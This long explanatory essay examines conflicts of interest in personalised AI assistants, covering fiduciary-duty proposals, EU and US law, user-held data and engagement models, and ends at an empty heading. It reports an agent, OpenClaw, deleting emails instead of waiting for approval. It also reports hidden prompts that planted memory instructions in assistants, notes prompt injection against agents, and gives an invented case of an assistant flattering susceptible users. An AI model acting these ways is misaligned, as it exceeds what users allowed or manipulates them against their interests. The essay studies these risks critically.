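Google told users in July 2026 that it would train its AI systems on photos and other material they upload through Search unless they opted out. As of 2026, Anthropic shows no ads in Claude, which removes one use for the data but not the others. Microsoft's practices are harder to determine. *Prompts, phone, location, social media*, a heise online article on an earlier comparison of AI companies, lists financial institutions and unspecified data brokers among the sources of personal data for Microsoft and its assistant Copilot.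 It also reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta had no single privacy policy for their AI products. The same comparison praised Anthropic and OpenAI for policies that were easy to find and read.

Outside companies have also tried to exploit assistants' memory. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The assistant's maker gains nothing from this, but it shows how valuable an entry in a user's saved memory could be to a seller.

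ChatGPT users can keep some contexts apart with a "project-only" setting, which prevents chats inside a project from drawing on outside conversations and vice versa. Ireri considers this a promising design. It works well for users who know in advance that a subject such as their divorce needs its own project, but less well for those who mention it in a chat about something else, such as a spreadsheet.

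Bogen's most serious examples, such as the insurance negotiation, are still predictions. So are the subtler harms that Sampson and Bogen describe, some of which would not benefit the platform. For example, an assistant might helpfully simplify its explanations for someone with limited English, but also suggest less skilled careers to them. Nobody would have intended this, and the advice would look ordinary to the user.

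### How far the comparison with social media holds

Bogen accepts that people who say "AI is not social media" may be right. A social feed selects from other people's posts, mostly without being asked, and its users pay nothing. An assistant usually responds to a request, so users have some idea of what a good result would be, and some of them pay. Both differences give the assistant's company more reason to serve the user than Facebook had in 2015.

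Memory may also be easier to judge than the data behind a news feed. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi, a colleague of Bogen's at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that people can look at what their assistant remembers and decide whether they are comfortable with it, which they can't do with model weights or data-sharing agreements. This argument was more convincing when ChatGPT's memory was a list of sentences. A summary that omits some of what the system uses gives people less to judge.

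Other differences make assistants more worrying than older platforms. Dash and colleagues note that those platforms stand between the people who make content and those who view it, whereas an assistant takes part in the conversation and can frame the choices itself. Ireri connects this with experiments on persuasion, including one in which University of Zurich researchers used a language model to infer Reddit users' age, gender and politics from their posts and then write arguments tailored to them. In preliminary results, the tailored messages were up to six times as persuasive as those written by people. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of using AI, but Ireri also cites a randomised trial in which people were more likely to agree with a model they were debating when it had access to their personal information. These experiments establish that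 a company could use personal data to persuade people, but no one has shown that an AI company does so for profit.

Bogen responds to these differences by arguing that good intentions have a poor record. Researchers proposed ways to align recommender systems with human values, teams inside the companies pushed for change and regulators published critical reports, yet engagement metrics remained central to ranking. Whether assistants will also prioritise engagement depends on what companies train them to increase. In the US, little besides the companies' own policies would prevent it. In the Stanford policy brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) conclude that without clear regulation, the public largely depends on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily.

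It may also be hard to find out whether the predictions have come true. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying how personalised advertising spread misinformation. It said their work violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed. Conversations with an assistant are more private than a social feed, and standard safety tests examine a model without any user's accumulated history. Both audits of ChatGPT's memory were possible only because users could obtain their own data and more than a thousand of them agreed to share it.

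## The case for separating the two interests by law or by user control

Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses what it knows about people, so it is risky to rely on the company's good intentions or on users leaving when it treats them badly. Two proposals try to protect users without relying on either. One would give the company behind an assistant a duty of loyalty to its users, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The other would leave personal data with users and let them decide which services can read it.

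### From doctors and lawyers to assistants

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, must act in the interest of a person who depends on their judgment. Erickson points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) that a doctor without this duty could talk a patient into costly treatment that did no good, and the patient would have no way to tell.

Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, first proposed in 2014 that the law should treat online companies similarly to doctors and lawyers, and he developed the theory in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Clients depend on the expertise of a doctor or lawyer who encourages them to confide and whose work they cannot easily check. Balkin argues that users of online services are in a similar position, since the companies keep their operations secret, ask people to trust them, and use information in ways that users can neither understand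 nor monitor. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries". Their duties could be narrower than a doctor's, depending on the business and the kind of trust it invites.

*The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020), a later restatement, lists three duties: confidentiality, care and loyalty. These duties would "run with the data", so a company could share information only with others who accepted the same obligations. Balkin expects this to change how digital companies make money. In return for the legal immunity that US law gives platforms, he also wants them to accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to theirs, and open their algorithms to government inspectors.

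Balkin was thinking mainly of companies such as Facebook, Google and Uber. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to assistants, which at the time meant Siri and Alexa. It calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. It argues that designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the company money, and prominently disclose any they cannot remove. It also argues that users or auditors should be able to see what the system optimises for and that, ideally, users could adjust it, for example by giving privacy more weight than price.

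Aguirre and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough. A company that only has to declare its conflicts will hide them in terms of use that nobody reads. If regulators forbid that, the declarations will become as common as cookie notices, and people will dismiss them just as quickly.

Some of their claims are less convincing. They suggest that an assistant could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no salary or pride to protect. But the company that trains it has revenue to protect, and that is the interest that can conflict with the user's. They also say that a loyal system should ideally learn a user's values from "revealed preferences", the preferences that people's choices show. If someone keeps buying headphones while trying to save money, this method would favour the momentary want over the considered goal.

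Loyalty to one person can also hurt others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally promises the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general, and the assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They propose that a loyal assistant should reflect the user's own manners and concern for other people, and give others' interests a minimum weight that the user cannot remove. They admit that this would not stop people who want to use an assistant for bad ends.

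### How a company could acquire the duty

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Benjamin Lange of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich gives the most detailed argument that the companies behind today's assistants owe fiduciary duties. Lange looks at the company's choices more than the assistant's replies.

His argument begins with the developer's discretionary control over an assistant. The developer decides how it behaves, what it remembers, what personality it presents and when it intervenes, and can change any of this later. These decisions affect users' time, attention, mental health and ability to think for themselves.

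Users are vulnerable to a company's training decisions because they cannot inspect the training data, the tests or the plans for the next version. They can turn off personalisation, keep things to themselves or leave, but none of this protects them from a decision the company made for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

Over weeks or months, users build up a conversation history with the assistant, adjust its settings, disclose personal facts and sometimes become attached to it. The more they have put into it, the more they depend on the developer to look after it well.

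Lange accepts that this kind of control does not by itself make someone a fiduciary. Employers have a great deal of discretion over matters that are important to their employees, but are not their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also give an undertaking, which is a commitment, made in words or through conduct, to serve another party, who then has good reason to rely on it. Lange argues that AI companies give this undertaking through design. They build an assistant for advice or support and make it attentive and apparently concerned for the user, which invites the user to depend on it. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even if a contract disclaims them.

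This is the most disputable step, because a business can be attentive without promising to put the customer's interests first. A waiter's attentiveness, for example, doesn't commit the restaurant to protecting the customer's finances. Lange replies that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much it encourages people to disclose, and how long the company designs it to be used. A tool for a single session would probably not qualify, but a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal context, would. On this view, a company that adds memory to its product also strengthens its obligations to its users. Public promises should count as well, and OpenAI's statement that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit is closer to an express undertaking than a friendly tone is.

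Erickson also bases the duty of loyalty on how the software is designed, arguing that software made to seem like an understanding adviser should come with an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the software, in answer to the possible objection that a tool, like a hammer, cannot owe anyone loyalty.

### Four duties

Lange thinks a company that has given the undertaking owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty means not putting the company's interests, or a third party's, above the users'. Care means making competent and well-informed decisions. Good faith limits the purposes for which the company may change the assistant, and candour requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

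Suppose a company has stored a note that a user is trying to spend less. It would breach its duty of loyalty if it used the note to time a subscription offer for when the user was least able to refuse. It would breach its duty of care if it never checked whether such offers were pushing people into debt. Its duty of candour would require it to tell users before it began using old notes in a materially different way.

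Care includes a duty to look for harm. Someone who reads their own chats one at a time may not notice that an assistant has been reinforcing a delusion for months, but the company could detect the pattern across many users. Lange says a company that could look but does not is already in breach. He also acknowledges a drawback, since a company must observe people more closely to detect what they cannot see themselves. The duty could therefore justify more of the data collection that worries Bogen. A company may choose a private design that limits what it can see, but not to avoid learning about harm.

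The duty of candour continues after a user has signed up. Lange cites a study of the companion app Replika by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved. Advance notice would have given people time to prepare or leave, though it would not have prevented all of the distress.

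Good faith is the least obvious of the duties because a company can breach it while trying to help. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. The developer expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. It has been loyal, careful and candid, but Lange thinks it has still wronged users who had set up the assistant to work differently, because they never authorised the company to impose its idea of their good. He would allow changes that the law requires or that protect children or third parties, and he suggests making other changes optional.

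This limit on paternalism is useful, but it gives existing users a strong claim to keep things as they are. Companies often cannot tell whether people like a setting because it helps them or because they are used to it. Lange would send such cases to independent reviewers, who would face the same difficulty but have less to gain from the answer.

### Why loyalty does not depend on harm

A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she partly owns breaches her duty even if the client profits. Nobody can be sure she would have chosen the same investment without a stake in it, and the client is entitled to a judgment free from that influence.

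Lange applies the same reasoning to assistants. A developer breaches loyalty when its interest in engagement influences decisions about how the system treats users, even if no user is worse off. This test is particularly useful for personalisation because harm is hard to prove. A court that required proof of damage would have to work out what an unbiased assistant would have suggested. Under a duty of loyalty, it could ask what the company trained the system to increase, and why.

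Agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, may also recognise a loss that the user hardly notices. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses the system prompt, the instructions that a company adds to a user's request, usually out of sight. If secret instructions conflict with the request, the agent may complete the task but deliver less than its full benefit, which the paper argues is a harm under agency law.

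A company must measure something to improve its product, so Lange distinguishes between kinds of measurement. Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company learns that the ratings are misleading and does not correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict, since they link decisions about users to the company's own gain.

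Under fiduciary law, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, for example by no longer training the assistant on retention. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, so that the interest remains but does not affect the company's judgment. To do this, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, having independent reviewers examine the training, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people responsible for them. Keeping advertising apart from answers inside one company is another way to neutralise a conflict. If neither approach works, the company must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

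Neutralising a conflict of interest may be harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, and a client can compare the two. An AI assistant may have been trained partly to increase a measure of engagement, and engineers may not be able to remove the influence of that training afterwards. Reorganising the company's teams would then do little to change a model they had already trained.

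It is not entirely clear how much this would forbid. Lange says companies may want engagement as long as they do not put it ahead of users' interests, but also that conflicted judgment is a breach whatever the outcome. Even a company funded by subscriptions wants renewals, so a very strict reading would prohibit every commercial assistant. A loose reading would let a company keep its retention targets and cite a review committee as proof of compliance, and Lange warns that companies may do roughly this. The most workable version would let a company hope for renewals and sales but stop it from using them as targets when it trains or configures the assistant.

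### Can a company serve both users and shareholders?

Balkin's proposal had attracted wide support by the time Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School criticised it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They agreed that dominant platforms needed regulation but thought Balkin's proposal was the wrong kind.

Khan and Pozen's main objection to a duty to users is that it would divide directors' loyalty. Most large US technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Addictive use and weak privacy are good for Facebook's business, so acting for its users would often mean earning less. Khan and Pozen argue that directors would have to breach one duty to fulfil the other. If shareholders came first, the duty to users would cover only what cost the company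 little. If users came first, Facebook would have to abandon advertising based on people's behaviour, which Balkin had said he was not proposing.

Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the fullest reply in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). He points out that Delaware law places its duty on directors, whereas Balkin would place his on the company. Directors must pursue profit within the law, and Delaware courts have held that a director who makes the company break the law is disloyal. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would therefore have to comply, just as they must comply with pollution limits that reduce profits.

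Tuch adds that courts rarely punish directors for earning too little. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith for the company's benefit. The standard counterexample is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan case in which Henry Ford in effect told the court that his company had made too much money. Large companies already combine the two roles. BlackRock, for example, managed $8.68 trillion for its clients at the end of 2020 and owed them fiduciary duties, while its directors owed theirs to BlackRock and its shareholders.

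This answers the objection from company law if the duty to users is a legal one. It offers less support for a purely moral duty like Lange's. Directors may choose to honour a moral duty if they believe trust will be profitable in the long run, but nothing in Tuch's argument would oblige them to.

Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company with such strong reasons to exploit its users could be their fiduciary. Tuch replies that fiduciary duties are often needed because one party is tempted to exploit the other. He adds that if complying required big changes to a company's business, those changes might be what users needed. He concedes that strict duties could cut off some sources of income, and that supporters have to say more precisely what the duties would cover.

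Some of the criticism applies more to Facebook than to an AI assistant. In *Symposium*, their summary of the article, Khan and Pozen note that doctors give individual, expert advice and need private information to do so, while Facebook provides a communications network and collects personal data as a condition of use. Like a doctor, an assistant gives individual advice, and it cannot discuss a symptom the user has not mentioned. Some users also pay for their assistant, whereas Khan and Pozen assumed a company whose only paying customers were advertisers.

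Their point about consent still applies. A client normally understands the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship, but in surveys more than two-thirds of Facebook users did not know that the company classified their interests and traits. ChatGPT users are in a similar position because the memory summary they can read is incomplete.

Khan and Pozen also fear that legislators who pass a fiduciary law will think they have dealt with the problem and leave the companies' market power and business models alone. Balkin agrees that competition law must change too, and Lange presents the duties he proposes as an addition to regulation, but neither can guarantee that legislators will do both.

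Other supporters treat the idea as a guide for writing laws. On TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove complained that Khan and Pozen took it "far too literally". In the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, Harold Feld noted that no court had found a company to be an information fiduciary, and argued that the concept was more useful as a model for privacy legislation. Legislators would then have to decide how far it should reach. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) asked whether strong duties should bind every business that collects data or only the most powerful. They observed that people's relationships with TikTok or Google are quite different from their relationships with doctors.

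In 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which followed Balkin's approach, but it did not pass.

### What the law already requires

Erickson notes that conversational assistants have no general fiduciary duty to their users. Existing laws cover parts of the problem, and EU laws go further than US laws.

The GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes, and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a shopping assistant, to improve its advice, stores a note that someone is saving money, the company cannot automatically use that note to advertise loans. It would need to show that the new purpose was compatible or find another legal basis, such as consent. Health data has stronger protection, and anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing. These rules address the right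 problem because they restrict how a company uses a fact, not only whether it holds it. But a company can weaken them by describing its original purpose broadly, for instance as personalising its services.

According to Wang and colleagues, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get a user's specific consent before combining personal data across their main services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over a "consent or pay" system that it said got round this requirement.

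Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. A video site, for example, can offer a feed that ignores the person's viewing history. The act also bans online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive characteristics, such as health or religion. Legislators wrote these rules with feeds and search results in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to an assistant that composes its own answers. Turning off profiling also removes the benefits of personalisation, and the option does not improve the terms for people who keep profiling on.

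The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, could address the conflict of interest more directly. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on topics including addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no obligations under the act yet.

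The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems intended for listed high-risk uses. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that this approach misses some harms an assistant can cause in ordinary life. An assistant that favours products on which its operator earns a commission may cost the user money without falling into any of the high-risk categories.

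The US has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require AI agent providers to register with the FTC and would forbid an agent from benefiting itself "to the detriment of the user". The proposal was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues published their brief.

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its AI cases in 2024 concerned exaggerated claims, such as DoNotPay's advertisements for an AI lawyer. An assistant that secretly favoured its owner's products might count as unfair, but Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how the agency would respond. FTC guidelines also require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that could affect their credibility. In principle, this should cover an assistant that recommends a sponsor's product, but regulators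 have not yet shown how they would enforce it.

State laws on AI companions are narrower. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the companion is not human. California adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors, including reminders to take a break. Neither law requires operators to put users' interests above their own, or stops them from using intimate conversations to sell things.

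California's privacy law lets people opt out of advertising based on their activity across different businesses. This may not help someone whose AI assistant selects ads based on their chats with it, because the data never leaves the company they gave it to. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but legislators replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a version that focuses on transparency.

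Genasci Smith and colleagues would fill the gap by making the developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and health. They cite Amazon, which in 2025 launched an agent that buys products from other shops on a customer's behalf. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. The fiduciary duty would apply within the task that the user has delegated and would forbid "undisclosed conflicts of interest". This is weaker than Lange's rule, because a company might comply by disclosing a conflict and carrying on. In the same brief, they explain that disclosure would often fail because users rarely see the options that an agent rejected and may have no better service to switch to.

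### Leaving the data with the user

Advocates of user-governed personalisation want users, rather than platforms, to hold the information that personalisation relies on. Amazon sees purchases and Google sees searches, but neither has a full picture of a person's life. Wang and colleagues argue that only the user can combine all this information, and that AI agents now make doing so practical.

The user first downloads their data from the platforms. Google lets people export their search and YouTube histories, Amazon provides past orders and searches, and Apple, Meta and X have similar tools. In the EU, people have a right under the GDPR to receive their data in a machine-readable form and transfer it elsewhere. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has extended this right to data from connected devices. The downloads may contain gigabytes of files in several formats, which few people could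 use by themselves. A language model can read them without converting them to a common format, and the user can add facts that no platform recorded, such as "I'm looking for a new hobby, something hands-on". The agent then searches for products or chooses among the platform's recommendations.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a study published in May 2026. Fifteen participants downloaded their data, kept it on their own computers, and removed or obscured sensitive details. They then used agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make two kinds of prediction.

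For the Amazon test, the agent received a year of a person's history and a list of products. The list mixed the person's purchases from the next three months with 40 decoys from related categories, and the agent had to rank the real purchases highest. In one condition it saw only Amazon data, and in the other it also saw searches, shopping activity and viewing history from Google. The researchers left out the last week of Google data before each prediction so that a search made just before a purchase could not reveal the answer. They repeated this for different dates, for a total of 351 tests.

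The agent suggested 20 YouTube videos to each participant. Half were based on the person's past viewing, and half on guesses about interests the person had not shown on the site. Participants judged whether they would want to watch each video, without knowing what data the agent had used.

| Measure | Data from one platform | With data from other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: tests with a real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
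| Amazon: real purchases that appeared in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| YouTube: all suggestions the person wanted | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| YouTube: suggestions based on past viewing | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| YouTube: guesses at new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The extra data helped most with new interests, as one would expect. The Amazon gains were small, but the researchers found them statistically significant. That result needs some caution because the 351 tests came from only 15 people, and repeated tests of the same person are not independent.

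The experiment also did not compare the agent with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommendations, only with the same agent given less data. Platforms know what millions of other customers bought, which helps with new products and unfamiliar subjects. Wang and colleagues accept this and see the platforms' data as complementary to the agent's. Their evidence shows that combining data improves predictions, but not that a user with an agent can do better than a large platform.

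Better predictions also do not necessarily mean better service. The Amazon test scored the agent on identifying what someone would buy, including purchases they later regretted, and a seller would value that ability as much as the buyer would. User control is valuable because the person can give the agent a different goal, such as spending less or finding something to repair, though the study did not test this.

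### A memory that moves between services

Downloading old files every few months is a clumsy way to keep an assistant informed. The Stanford HAI workshop report of March 2026 proposes a permanent memory that belongs to the user and that many applications can read. Stanford, the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business organised the workshop.

In this design, applications would never receive the entire store. An application would request what it needed, and software acting for the user would check its permissions, select the relevant entries, remove unrelated details and record the request. The report describes a pupil named Alice who switches mathematics programs. She lets the new program see only her progress and how she likes to learn. The program can adapt to her on the first day and send updates back to her profile, and she can later withdraw its access.

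The memory would also label which information the user had stated and which a model had inferred, and the user could correct both. An assistant could then treat "I am a vegetarian" differently from a guess based on three restaurant bookings.

Solid, one of the earlier projects with similar aims, gives people personal "pods" in which to store data and grant permissions. Stanford HAI attributes its limited adoption partly to the work of hosting a pod and the small number of applications that use one. More generally, people do not want to keep entering facts about themselves, and old entries become wrong unless someone updates them. Language models could reduce this work by letting people state or correct a preference in an ordinary sentence.

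But the companies have to cooperate. The workshop participants found no common format for preferences and goals, no shared system of permissions and no agreed way to export memories with their meaning intact. Wang and colleagues note that platforms have the incentive and the resources to do only the minimum that portability laws require. They cite Facebook, which gradually restricted outside access to its data as the data became more valuable. Balkin's demand that platforms let other applications connect would help.

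### Security, effort and whoever supplies the agent

A store of someone's messages, purchases, health and finances would be a good target for thieves. An attacker may not need to break into it, because agents read web pages and emails, which can contain hidden instructions that cause the agent to disclose data (prompt injection). Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside data, makes permission checks optional.

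Agents can also do damage when there is no attacker and no commercial conflict of interest. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

Permissions are also limited because, after Alice withdraws a program's access to her profile, the program may still have copies of what it read. Only a law or contract can forbid the company from keeping or reusing those copies, and she has to trust the company to obey it.

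Wang and colleagues regard effort and cost as temporary problems. They note that syncing photographs between devices once required a cable and now happens automatically. This is plausible, but platforms are also making it easier for users to give them data. A ChatGPT user can already connect email, a bank account and health records without downloading any files. This weakens the claim that platforms can never assemble a full picture of someone's life. Many people will help them because connecting an account is much less work than managing an archive.

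The agent's supplier may also have a conflict of interest. If the agent runs on a company's servers, that company can see the combined data, which reveals more than any single platform knew. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be worse than the current arrangement. They suggest running models on the user's own device, or on servers with protected hardware that stops the operator from reading the data. Stanford HAI found that most memory systems still depended on models in the cloud.

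Agents could also come from suppliers with different interests, such as non-profits. Consumer Reports, in *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, suggests that non-profits could distinguish their agents by assuring people that the agents put users first. A non-profit would still have to pay for computing, but it would have no shareholders to satisfy.

The duty of loyalty becomes relevant again with commercial agents, because a user who has moved all their data from five platforms to one agent has more reason than before to want its supplier bound by law. A user who runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and use) at home avoids handing over the data, but the model's behaviour still reflects its developer's training. Lange leaves open whether the developer or the person running the model would then owe the user anything.

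## Does what keeps users returning also serve them?

Platforms often judge their systems by engagement because they can easily record return visits, session length and ratings for every user. Whether this harms users depends on how closely engagement tracks benefit, and on how the platform uses what it learns about each person when the two differ.

### What more information guarantees

A standard result in decision theory is that free information never lowers the best expected value a decision-maker can achieve for the quantity it is maximising. Suppose a platform wants to maximise R, the chance that a user returns. Without personal data, it has to choose one style of answer for everyone. With data, it can choose a different style for each kind of user, but it can also ignore the data and use the single style it would have chosen anyway. Its best policy with the data must therefore achieve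 at least as high an R as its best policy without it.

The argument covers only R. The policy that maximises R may raise, lower or not change B, the benefit to the user.

An invented example shows how B can fall. People ask an assistant what it thinks of their business idea, and it can answer plainly or flatter them. Nine in ten users are discerning, and one in ten is susceptible to flattery.

| | Discerning users (90%) | Susceptible users (10%) |
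|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning after a plain answer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chance of returning after a flattering answer | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Benefit of a plain answer | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit of a flattering answer | 0.4 | −1 |

If the platform cannot tell users apart, giving everyone plain answers produces a return rate of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59. Flattering everyone produces 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. The platform therefore gives everyone plain answers, and the average benefit is 1.

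Now suppose the system learns which users are susceptible and flatters only them. For that tenth of users, the benefit falls from 1 to −1, while the rest still get the plain answer and notice no change. The return rate rises to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.62, and the average benefit falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

A platform that maximised benefit instead would give everyone the plain answer with or without the data. The average benefit would stay at 1 and the return rate at 0.59, so the data would neither help nor do harm here.

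Data can also help users. Suppose the susceptible users are people who lose heart easily, and the warmer answer is worth 1.2 to them instead of −1. A platform that maximised benefit would use the data to encourage them, which would raise the average benefit to 1.02. A platform that maximised returns would do the same, because the return figures have not changed. The company sees returns rise from 0.59 to 0.62 in both versions of the example, so it cannot tell from that figure whether it is helping or harming these people.

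The platform can gain from flattery without being sure who is susceptible. Flattery adds 0.3 of a visit for each susceptible user and loses 0.1 for each discerning one, so it increases total visits from any group in which more than a quarter are susceptible. If a profile raises the estimated share of susceptible users in a group from 10% to 30%, the platform has reason to flatter the whole group, even though 70% of them would visit more if given plain answers.

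The theorem assumes that users behave the same way whether or not the platform has the data. If people hold back or leave because they dislike how a company uses what it knows, the company can lose by knowing more, which is the argument from trust.

### Impulses and considered preferences

The example assumes that some people come back to things that are bad for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how a related problem can arise even on a platform run only to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

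In the model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as the person's own. The person looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is what the person could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
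- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the person views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, they stay only as long as impulse keeps them there, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average and costs them W each time. Therefore:

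Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self decides not to visit at all, and both quantities are zero. Setting v at 2 and W at 1 gives these results:

| Content | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, not moreish (p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
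| q = 0.8, p = 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have equally long sessions, but the user gains nothing in one and 10 in the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions will lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the longest session the platform can get leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. In this model, the freedom to leave protects users only from a service that is worse than doing something else.

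The things that hook people are often also more enjoyable. If each item's value rises with its moreishness (v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8), the net benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to about 6. It then falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items. A company that followed engagement would benefit users at first, but its session data would not show when that benefit began to fall.

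The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions favour platforms. It assumes that people correctly predict whether a visit will be worthwhile, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what someone wants later. But it also gives no value to impulsive pleasure, which seems too strict when the fun is harmless. The model fits feeds better than most uses of an assistant, because a question about a tax form, for example, has a natural end. An assistant's closest equivalent to a feed's next video is probably a chat for company, or an offer of further help at the end of each reply.

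### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want the things they engage with. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to record the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

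The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
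| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm therefore increased use even though it chose political posts that people said they wanted less. Across all posts, people said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues had reasoned that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back, so they expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

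The researchers then re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. What people say they want may therefore be a better target than their clicks, but it may not be good for them, or for anyone else, in every respect. The study could not show what a platform might achieve by re-ranking all the posts available to it, because the researchers had only about twenty per person to work with, and Twitter had picked half of those for engagement.

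The study captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking did not significantly affect political polarisation over up to three months. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but weaker evidence of lasting harm. A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values those users say they hold. It traces the mismatch to tensions in users' own engagement, which is roughly what a model of two selves would predict.

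### Training language models on users' reactions

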